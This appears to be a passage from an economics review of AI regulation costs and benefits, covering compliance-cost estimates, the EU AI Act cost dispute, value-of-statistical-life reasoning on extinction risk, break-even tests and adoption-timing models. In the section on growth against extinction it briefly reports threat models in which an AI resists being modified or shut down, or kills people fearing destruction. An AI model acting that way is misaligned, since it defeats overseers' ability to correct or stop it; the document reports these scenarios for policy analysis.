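Rinehart's preferred estimate, which assumes full coverage at official wages, falls from roughly $40–60 billion for the two rules together to $4–6 billion, still a large cost for one state.

Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, used the same method on AB 1018, a broader bill on automated decisions. He reports ten-year costs of $620,000 to $8.3 million per firm, and a total for the economy that could reach the low trillions. The $8.3 million figure probably contains the same error. The highest first-year cost for a developer was $132,000, so reaching $8.3 million would require about $1 million in each of the nine later years. Nothing in the bill, including the third-party audits that begin in 2030, seems likely to make compliance seven or eight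 times more expensive after the first year.

### Asking language models for the hours

The discounting slip doesn't affect the more original part of Rinehart's work. In early 2025, he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with each rule. The third rule was a federal reporting rule, discussed below.

| Hours per firm | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
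|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that officials may systematically underestimate the burden, but also calls all of the estimates "heroic". The first-year evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. ChatGPT's range for risk assessments includes the official figure, its range for automated decisions is mostly below the official figure, and Grok's estimate for federal reporting is close to the government's.

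The two estimates may also measure different things. The official 120 hours covers only what the rule adds to existing law, but a model asked how long compliance takes may well count the whole risk assessment, which Behnke and colleagues agree would take much longer. If so, 400 hours and 120 hours could both be right.

Agreement among the models is weak evidence too. They were trained on much of the same text, which could not include timesheets from firms that had complied with the rule, because the rule did not yet exist. For AB 1018, the highest of four models' ten-year cost estimates was 13.4 times the lowest, but the highest was for a firm that builds these systems and the lowest was for a firm that uses them. For New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers, their first-year estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours.

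The models can help identify assumptions that deserve a second look. All three gave estimates of recurring costs well above the official ones, and the official figure of 15% to 30% was one of the least supported numbers in the assessment. The models can also list tasks that an official might overlook. Before trusting their totals, an analyst would want to test them on older rules with measured costs. If a model's estimates for those rules were consistently double the true hours, the analyst could halve its estimate for a new rule.

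LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, expects AI to make some compliance tasks cheaper. If so, a ten-year estimate that assumes compliance takes the same number of hours every year is too high in the later years. LawAI also suggests "automatability triggers", under which a regulation would take effect only once AI tools could automate compliance with it.

### A federal rule for frontier developers

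The California rules apply to tens of thousands of ordinary businesses. The standard cost model calculation looks very different for a rule on frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that train the most powerful models, or own very large computing clusters, to report to it every quarter. The reports would cover training plans, security measures, who holds the model weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

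Rinehart reports that the department estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for between zero and 15 companies. That is 333 hours each for 15 companies, or about 83 hours per quarterly report, and 1,000 hours each for five companies. The department did not convert the hours to dollars. At an assumed $150 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $750,000, a trivial sum in this industry.

Three business groups objected that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, a payments company, suggested that compliance might cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Even at the higher figure, 15 companies would pay a total of about $12 million a year. A sixteenfold error in the official estimate would matter a lot for a rule covering 50,000 firms, but it would hardly affect the case for or against this one. Serious objections to such a rule would have to concern something other than paperwork,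 such as leaks of trade secrets.

Official estimates are sometimes far off. The GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) examined how four federal bodies estimate how many hours their forms and surveys take to complete. They generally relied on existing data, such as past experience with the same form. That method is reasonable for a tax return but not much help with a new kind of AI report. The GAO also found that these bodies often consulted the public without explicitly asking whether the estimates were right.

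Of the 200 information requests that the GAO examined closely, 76 did not properly convert hours into dollars, and the White House budget office approved them anyway, according to FEDweek. Agencies also missed errors in their own arithmetic. One request understated the burden by as much as $270 million, while another overstated it by more than 12 million hours. These two examples suggest that official estimates are unreliable, but they don't show that the estimates are usually too low.

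The remedy is to measure what firms spend once a rule applies. A regulator could ask a random sample of companies to log the hours they spend on compliance for a year. Researchers could also use data on occupations and tasks, as Trebbi and Zhang did for the whole economy. California's rules would be a natural place to start because the results could be checked against a published prediction of 120 hours.

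### The EU AI Act and the 17% figure

The best-known dispute over the cost of an AI law was about what one percentage covered. For the European Commission's 2021 proposal, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, and two consultancies estimated that the requirements for high-risk AI systems would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it, according to a summary by DataGuidance, a legal information service. The requirements cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

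The Center for Data Innovation, a pro-industry think tank, used this to estimate the cost to the whole economy. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller put the yearly cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS replied unusually bluntly to this use of its work and made two main corrections. First, the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of all AI systems, but the think tank seemed to have applied it to all AI investment. Second, a company pays the full 17% only if it does none of the required work already, and most developers presumably already check that their systems are accurate.

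The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk. If these systems attract an average share of investment, the first correction alone reduces €31 billion to between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion, or about €3.1 billion at the midpoint. The second correction would lower these figures further, by an amount that depends on how much firms already do.

Mueller stood by the estimate. He told Tech Monitor that the Commission's 10% was arbitrary and that sectors making up as much as 35% of the economy were exposed. Officials answered that the law covers only particular uses within those sectors. CEPS notes that in education, for example, the law covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, not every program a school might buy. Even applying Mueller's 35% to AI investment gives about €11 billion over five years, almost two-thirds less than his headline figure.

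His objection about the baseline was stronger. If companies already do what the law requires, he said, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place." A Commission spokesperson replied that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". Both points can hold if some firms are careful and others are not. The law then costs careful firms little and changes little about what they do, so most of its costs and benefits come from careless firms. If the Commission justifies the law by its effect on careless firms, its cost estimate must include what those firms will pay to comply.

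The €400,000 figure has a similar history. CEPS had estimated that a new quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls how it designs and tests a product, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS suspects that Mueller added the two largest numbers. The sum is a fair upper limit on the first-year cost for a company without such a system. It is misleading as a typical cost, because a company that already has a system doesn't need another, and one system can serve several products. The Commission told Tech Monitor that a company facing the full amount would be a "truly exceptional case", although a software start-up could plausibly be in that position.

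The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to which the 17% applies.

### What a month's delay costs

The disputes so far all concern money that firms spend, but a frontier developer may lose more in time. In the Cato paper discussed earlier, *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, Levine (2025) argues for restraint on the ground that AI rules carry opportunity costs of this kind. The invented audit rule shows how to estimate these costs.

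The rule's twelve yearly audits cost $120 million in fees. The standard cost model also includes the developers' staff time. If preparing for an audit takes 5,000 hours at $150 an hour, plus 25% for overheads, staff time adds $0.94 million per audit, or about $11 million a year.

Each audit also delays a release by one month. Suppose a new model adds $6 billion a year in value over the best alternative, which might be a rival's. That value includes both the developer's profit and what the model is worth to users beyond what they pay. A one-month delay then costs $500 million per release. With twelve releases a year, the delays cost $6 billion a year, or 50 times the audit fees.

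If four of the six developers would have accepted the same audits and delays without the law, the cost of delay falls to $2 billion, still far above the $100 million that triggers a full federal analysis.

The $6 billion is an assumption, and it is high for a minor upgrade. But a one-month delay still costs more than a $10 million audit as long as the release adds more than $120 million a year.

The estimate also assumes that the developer keeps working on its next model while the auditors examine the current one. If work stops during each audit, the delays accumulate, so the developer's first release is one month late, its second two months late, and so on. The cost is then $9 billion for the first twelve releases and $21 billion for the next twelve. But a delay also postpones any harm the model would have done, and an analyst should count that as a benefit.

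On these numbers, lawmakers who want to make the rule cheaper should probably focus more on shortening the delay than on lowering the auditor's fee. At $6 billion a year, each day of delay costs about $16 million per release, so an auditor who charged twice as much but finished a day sooner would be cheaper overall. If auditors could do most of their work during the developer's own final tests and delay each release by only a week, the yearly cost of delay for all twelve releases would fall from $6 billion to about $1.4 billion.

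## Putting a value on reduced catastrophic risk

The hypothetical audit rule costs $120 million a year in fees and perhaps $6 billion in delay. Whether that is too much depends on what the audits prevent, and in the worst AI accidents the main harm would be deaths. Economists put a monetary value on preventing deaths using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the value of many small reductions in the risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided.

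### Where the value of a statistical life comes from

The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $10 million.

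American agencies mostly use wages to infer how much money people require to accept a risk of death. If a job carries an extra yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 and pays $1,000 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it are accepting $10 million per expected death. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that European agencies tend to ask people directly in surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the current figure at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. This section uses $10 million for simplicity.

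The value of a statistical life is an idea with military roots. The US Air Force once estimated that an ejection system for pilots would cost $80 million to design. From the system's full cost and the one to three lives it might save each year, an analyst named Carlson calculated that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at no less than $1.17 million to $9 million, according to Conversable Economist's *The origins of the value of a statistical life concept* (2014). Thomas Schelling introduced the term in a 1968 essay. He hoped to avoid a moral argument by writing about risks instead of individual lives, but Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, judges that this only made the argument worse.

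Much of the trouble with the value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from its name. The VSL is not what anyone would pay to escape certain death, or accept in exchange for dying. It also omits some losses. When the Transportation Department decided to require better rear visibility in cars, it pointed out that the victims are often very young children and that the driver is sometimes the child's parent. Sunstein, in *The Limits of Quantification*, notes that the standard figure leaves out the parent's lifelong anguish.

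An official value matters only if agencies use it. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the EPA said in January 2026 it would stop putting a money value on health benefits when it sets air pollution limits and would count only the costs to industry. An analysis of an AI safety rule done that way would show only costs, however many lives the rule saved.

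### Jones's case for spending 1% of GDP

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies the VSL to human extinction. Jones, a Stanford economist, had earlier modeled how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. The paper starts with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in economic activity to deal with a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

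The comparison is rough. Jones acknowledges that 4% may not have been the right amount to spend on Covid. The 0.3% also measures deaths that happened despite the response, while the value of the response depends on the deaths it prevented.

If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 5–10% of income a year. A program would be worth this much only if it removed the whole risk.

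Jones then builds a model to allow for programs that remove only part of it. A person with income *y* spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The best *x* maximizes

*u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V*,

where *u* is the satisfaction from consuming now, *δ(x)* is the probability of extinction at the end of the period, *V* is the value of life after that, and *β* is a discount factor. At the best *x*, the last dollar spent on safety costs as much satisfaction today as it adds by making survival more likely:

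*u′(y − x) = −δ′(x)·β·V*.

The answer therefore depends on how fast the risk falls as spending rises. Jones assumes that

*δ(x) = δ₀·[(1 − φ) + φ·e^(−αx)]*,

where *δ₀* is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the share of it that money can remove, and *α* measures how effective the money is. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and it arrives in ten years. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones sets *α* by assuming that a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, and cites no data for that assumption.

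With these values, the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, for example, and the removable share from 0% to 100%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion.

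### An error in the model's costs

The spending percentages in Jones's model are too high because it counts the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. In the baseline case, spending 15.8% of income for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of income per person. By Jones's own figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of income, so the spending would exceed the largest possible benefit.

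The right-hand column below charges for all ten years and leaves everything else as Jones set it.

| Case | Best yearly spending, as published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| Initial risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 20% of the risk is removable instead of 50% | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of it | 12.5% | About 0 |
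| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% | About 5% |

The same correction would raise the share of Monte Carlo runs with no spending from 33% to roughly 85%. This calibration therefore doesn't support Jones's conclusion about present generations, though the conclusion could still be right. Of these cases, only the one that counts future people clearly justifies spending.

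The $100,000 step is unaffected, and it leads to a simpler test. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $3.1 trillion. The lives of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, are worth $3,400 trillion. The program breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.09 percentage points, or about a tenth of a 1% risk. On Jones's baseline curve, it would cut the risk by only 0.03 percentage points.

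Shulman and Thornley reach a favorable answer with a much more optimistic assumption about effectiveness. They propose a ten-year, $400 billion program against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and expect it to cut the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, those lives are worth $646 billion. The program's assumed risk reduction per dollar is more than 20 times that of Jones's baseline curve. They defend the 0.1 points as a low bar, since the program would only have to prevent a catastrophe in one of every 1,000 ways the decade might go. But most of the money is for pandemic defenses, and AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion.

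Neither assumption about effectiveness comes from measurement, but the first dollars probably do the most good. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) cites an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. Counting only American lives, raising that to $1 billion for a year would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 4 million. The case for this increase is much easier to believe than the case for spending $310 billion.

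### Whether the value carries over to extinction

The main difficulty in applying the VSL here is whether the loss of everyone at once is equal to the sum of the individual deaths. The size of the risk to each person is a lesser problem. The VSL comes from small risks and might not hold for large ones, but a 1% risk over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is at the top of the range that the EPA says its rules usually address.

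Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses government spending on asteroid defense to estimate the value placed on reducing catastrophic risk. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion on a program that halved the risk of a devastating impact. Over ten years, this lowers the probability of losing the US population by 1.2 in 100,000, which prevents about 4,000 expected deaths. The implied value of a life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

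Her estimate treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed everyone in the country. Counting only the asteroids that could end civilization raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still very low.

This shows what governments do, but they may be getting it wrong. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge tiny probabilities. She also points to free-riding, where each country spends too little because a country that prevents an extinction pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Indifference is probably not the explanation, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defense.

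Simple addition could also give too low a value. It leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that it ignores disasters that kill nobody, such as an extreme concentration of political power.

### From a budget to a rule

An estimate of what safety is worth sets a ceiling on what society should pay for a given cut in risk, but even a sound estimate doesn't justify any particular rule. The audit rule still has to produce that cut at a lower cost than the alternatives. Jones's model includes no laws or companies, only a sum of money that buys safety. In the interview with Gilson, Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, but that proposal would need its own analysis.

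It may not be possible to reduce the risk without also affecting how fast AI develops. Lashkari notes that most proposals would do both. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically. The cost would then be the lost benefits of AI, which could be far larger than any research budget.

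Gans also doubts the risk itself. In the scenario he considers, a superintelligent AI kills people because it fears that they will destroy it. But AI is so valuable that people aren't slowing it down, and for the same reason they have no motive to destroy it. Gans concludes that the AI would have reason to attack only once it stopped being economically useful.

The argument covers only one route to catastrophe. It doesn't apply to a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, a danger that Jones also considers, and Gans agrees that malicious use deserves more attention. The value of AI in general also doesn't protect any particular system, because companies routinely modify and replace valuable models. Shulman and Thornley describe how an AI might resist being changed or turned off because that would stop it from reaching its goal.

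Another objection is that other programs save lives for far less money. A commenter replying to Impatient_Longtermist points out that charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, or 1/2,000 of the VSL. With $1 billion, these charities would save 200,000 people if they could expand that far at the same cost per life. To save as many people on average, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 40,000.

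The post's author replies that Jones was addressing policymakers, who count American lives and use standard values. This is a fair defense, because the VSL measures what people would pay for their own safety, and a government that regulates cars or drinking water doesn't first ask whether the money would save more lives abroad. The objection is much stronger for a philanthropist, who can spend the money anywhere.

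### Break-even analysis

Nobody knows how much the audit rule would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Break-even analysis avoids the problem at first by working out how large the reduction would have to be. If the rule costs *C* a year and a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, the rule breaks even when it cuts the yearly probability by

*Δp = C / L*.

If each death is valued at $10 million, a catastrophe that kills one million people causes a loss of $10 trillion, leaving out damage to property and the economy. To cover the audit fees alone, the rule has to cut the yearly probability of such a catastrophe by 1.2 in 100,000. Adding the $6 billion cost of delay raises the required cut to about 6 in 10,000, which is 51 times as large.

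These numbers mean little unless compared with the risk without the rule. The table shows how much of that risk the audits would have to remove.

| Yearly risk without the rule | Fees only | Fees and a one-week delay | Fees and a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.12% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 15% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 in 100,000 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

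"Impossible" means that the rule would cost more than the entire expected loss. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 a year should therefore reject the one-month version, however good the auditors are. For someone who puts it at 1 in 100, the audits need to remove only 6% of the risk to justify that version. At 1 in 1,000, the length of the delay matters a great deal, because the audits could plausibly remove the 15% of the risk needed to justify a shorter delay but probably not the 61% needed to justify a month.

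The table assumes that all twelve audits are additional. If only four are, the required cut is two-thirds smaller, but those four audits have to produce all of it.

Sunstein recommends break-even analysis for rules whose benefits are hard to quantify. In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) warns that the method encourages officials to treat a rule as a yes-or-no choice. The Justice Department's proposed standards for preventing prison rape passed the test so easily that several commentators asked for stricter ones. The department refused, for reasons Farber finds unconvincing. The $20 million audit described earlier could pass just as easily, even though the $10 million audit is the better choice.

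### When nobody can estimate the cut

An analyst can often give a range for the risk when a single number would be a guess. If the whole range is above or below the break-even point, the decision is easy. Farber doubts that agencies can set the limits of such a range reliably. Officials failed to foresee that terrorists would use airliners as weapons, or that a tsunami would cause a nuclear meltdown. An agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident may also start to treat a small risk as zero.

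Agencies can instead ask outside experts through a structured survey, a method called expert elicitation. For a break-even test, the useful question is how much the rule would cut the risk, but researchers much more often ask how large the risk is. The method of combining the answers also affects the result. Suppose nine experts say that the audits would cut the yearly risk by 1 in a million and a tenth expert says 1 in 100. The median is far below the break-even point of 6 in 10,000, but the average is about 1 in 1,000, which is above it.

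Cost-benefit analysis works with expected losses, so the average is the right figure if all ten experts are equally credible. But one expert's estimate then determines the result, so it is worth finding out what that expert knows. The survey questions also need careful wording. Shulman and Thornley note that machine learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed only slightly.

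Other methods don't require the analyst to settle on one probability. Under a worst-case rule, which economists call max-min, the analyst considers several theories of the risk and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the yearly risk of the million-death catastrophe is 1 in 100 under one theory and 1 in 100,000 under another, and the audits remove a fifth of the risk under both.

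| Yearly expected loss plus cost of the rule | No audits | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $86.1 billion |
| Risk is 1 in 100,000 | $0.1 billion | $6.2 billion |

The worst outcome is $100 billion without audits and $86.1 billion with them, so max-min favors the audits. Farber describes a milder version that takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Here it favors the audits if the worst case gets a weight of more than about 31%. The weight is a judgment about how cautious to be, and officials would have to defend it openly.

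Max-min doesn't always favor regulation. If we add a third theory, in which the risk is 1 in 100 and the audits are useless, the worst outcome with audits becomes $106.1 billion, and the audits fail the same rule. Whoever chooses the theories can therefore determine whether max-min favors audits.

Farber also discusses reliability constraints, which keep the odds of a specified disaster below a fixed level. Legislators could, for instance, set the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year and look for the cheapest way to meet it. This avoids putting a price on lives, but someone still has to estimate whether a policy meets the limit.

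All of these examples use a catastrophe of one size, which can be badly misleading. Suppose an accident that kills one million people has a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident only five times rarer. Accidents that kill one million people then cause 100 expected deaths a year, while those that kill 10 million, 100 million and one billion cause 200, 400 and 800. An analyst who counted only the smallest accidents would miss more than 90% of the expected deaths. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed.

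The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its limit in a 2009 paper on climate change. People have never observed extreme warming, so they can't rule out very bad outcomes, and the probability of those outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. Weitzman also made the standard assumption that the harm from further losses grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. The argument seems to apply at least as well to AI, which has a much shorter record than the climate does.

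William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions and would commit society to paying almost anything to avoid a tiny risk. Robert Pindyck showed that the infinity disappears if there is a limit on how much a further loss can hurt, and that a fat-tailed risk then need not justify more spending than a thin-tailed one. Weitzman accepted that a limit was needed but thought the answer would depend heavily on the limit chosen.

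The VSL provides such a limit, though a debatable one. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost Americans $3,400 trillion. At that value, the audit rule, with its month of delay, would be worth having if it cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 1 in 550,000. No survey or experiment now available could detect a reduction that small.

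## When to restrict a risky technology, and by what means

Break-even analysis evaluates a rule using today's evidence. A government can also hold a technology back, watch what happens and decide later. Whether that is wise depends mostly on how people learn about the harm, and on whether they could still withdraw the technology if it proved dangerous.

### The case for waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy whose sectors use an old technology and can each switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. For example, it might be impossible to remove chatbots from secondary schools even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

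Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let *μ* be the probability that one is, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would then strike. Every quiet year is good news, so *μ* falls:

*dμ/dt = −λ·μ·(1 − μ)*.

If *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year, *μ* drops to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology once its extra output this year is worth more than the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That expected loss is *μ·λ·η·K*, where *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back and *K* is the present value of what it would then lose. Sectors with little to lose should therefore switch early, and the others should follow as *μ* falls. Gradual adoption is best because a sector that hasn't switched when a disaster happens has nothing to undo and has lost only some output by waiting.

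In their main illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows at 2% a year, that half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would be stuck with it, and that the damage in a stuck sector is one to five times its output. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Their formula also gives the earlier dates in this table.

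| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sector switches | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Faster progress brings the first switch forward but pushes the last one back. At first, a technology that improves faster outperforms the old one sooner, which makes switching attractive. Later, the growing damage from a disaster matters more. Delay also loses relatively little of the technology's value when output grows almost as fast as the model's 4% discount rate, because most of that value then lies far in the future.

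That last effect deserves some suspicion. The model works only if growth stays below the discount rate, and optimal adoption falls toward zero as growth approaches 4%, so the 60-year figure comes from a case very close to that limit. Someone who expects AI to raise growth to 10% a year can't use these numbers. The result also assumes that after a disaster the damage exceeds the benefits in every sector. Without that assumption, faster growth can speed up adoption.

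### The case for finding out by use

In this model, people learn as time passes, and they would learn just as much if no sector used the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that one assumption and often reaches the opposite recommendation. In Gans's model, people discover harm only through use, and the probability of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

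Suppose that a new use of AI brings $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods. There is a 35% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does $30 billion of damage per period. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| How people learn about the harm | Can they withdraw it? | Best level of use in the first period | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
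| They don't | Either | None | $0 |
| By using it | Yes | Full | $5.4 billion |
| By using it | No | 46% | $0.9 billion |
| In a lab that detects half of all harms | Either | None | $2.7 billion |

If society uses the technology throughout the economy, it expects to lose $0.5 billion in the first period but learns whether the technology is safe. There is a 65% chance that it is safe and earns another $10 billion, and that chance is worth $5.85 billion today. If the technology can't be withdrawn, the best policy is to try it on less than half of the economy. Learning in the lab strengthens the case for waiting, because it doesn't expose anyone to the technology.

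More generally, if *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and *β* the weight on the second period, full use of a reversible technology is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below

*(1 + β)·b / (d + β·b)*.

The limit is 49% in the example, compared with 33% if nobody learns anything. The January 2024 draft of the paper has a minus sign in the formula's denominator, which would raise the limit to 90%, but that sign doesn't follow from the payoffs in the paper's proof. The argument still holds with the sign corrected, but it supports much less risk-taking than the printed formula does.

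The disagreement therefore depends on whether laboratory tests can reveal the harm. Gans expects laboratory results to apply in real use for drugs or building materials, but to apply poorly when people change their behavior in response to the product, as they do with a social media algorithm. By that reasoning, developers can test before release whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but they can't test its effect on an election that way. Learning from use also works only if enough people survive the harm to act on what they learn.

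A small release may be enough to learn about a product's risks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who tries a product on *n* people and learns something with probability *(n/κ)^a*, where *κ* is the number of users that would guarantee an answer. If *a* is 0.1, a trial on 1% of *κ* has a 63% chance of success, and trying the product is then nearly as safe as testing it in a lab. If *a* is 0.5, the chance is only 10%. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a trial.

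### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a harm from which nobody recovers. Using advanced AI for another year raises consumption by a proportion *g* but carries a probability *δ* of human extinction. Society should continue as long as

*g > δ·v*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and the yearly risk is 1%, another year gains 10% and costs 6%. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once.

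Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so even in the 1% case the risk eventually stops being worth taking. The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, society should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk.

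A second version of the model treats extinction as a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts the technology. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* about 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk, because the satisfaction it can bring has an upper limit. Longer lives justify much more, because they are the same kind of good that extinction would take away. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends more on medical progress than on economic growth.

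When Jones gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk rises above 90% if AI halves the death rate. Part of that rise occurs because the model holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean more people, each of whom adds to total welfare. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. And it leaves out spending money or time to make the technology safer before using it.

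### Who gives up the computing power

Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies where an AI lab can get the chips for that extra safety. (Li Gan is not Joshua Gans, of the learning model.) A lab divides its chips among serving customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. To do more safety research, it has to take chips from customers or from capabilities research.

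The model covers an 18-month "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the top human experts. At first, capability research has 50% of the computing power, customers have 45%, and safety has 5%. A regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The regulator also can't delay any new capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

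If the lab takes the chips from customers, they lose services now, but new capabilities arrive on schedule. Taking the chips from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrives but also means the lab spends longer at each level of danger. On balance, taking a percentage point from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than taking it from customers.

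How much customers lose when the lab takes that point of safety compute from capability research depends on how many research chips the lab can turn over to them after the takeoff. If it can turn over all of them, finishing late deprives customers of a lot of services, and they lose 68% more than if the lab had taken the point from them directly. If it can turn over none, they lose 6% less. Taking the point from research is better for customers only if they would have less than 63.5% of the computing power after the takeoff.

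If the extra chips for safety come from customers, devoting a constant 14.8% of computing power to safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of that computing power early lowers the probability to 51%. This plan starts with over a third of all computing power in safety and then tapers off, because early discoveries protect against all the danger still to come. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

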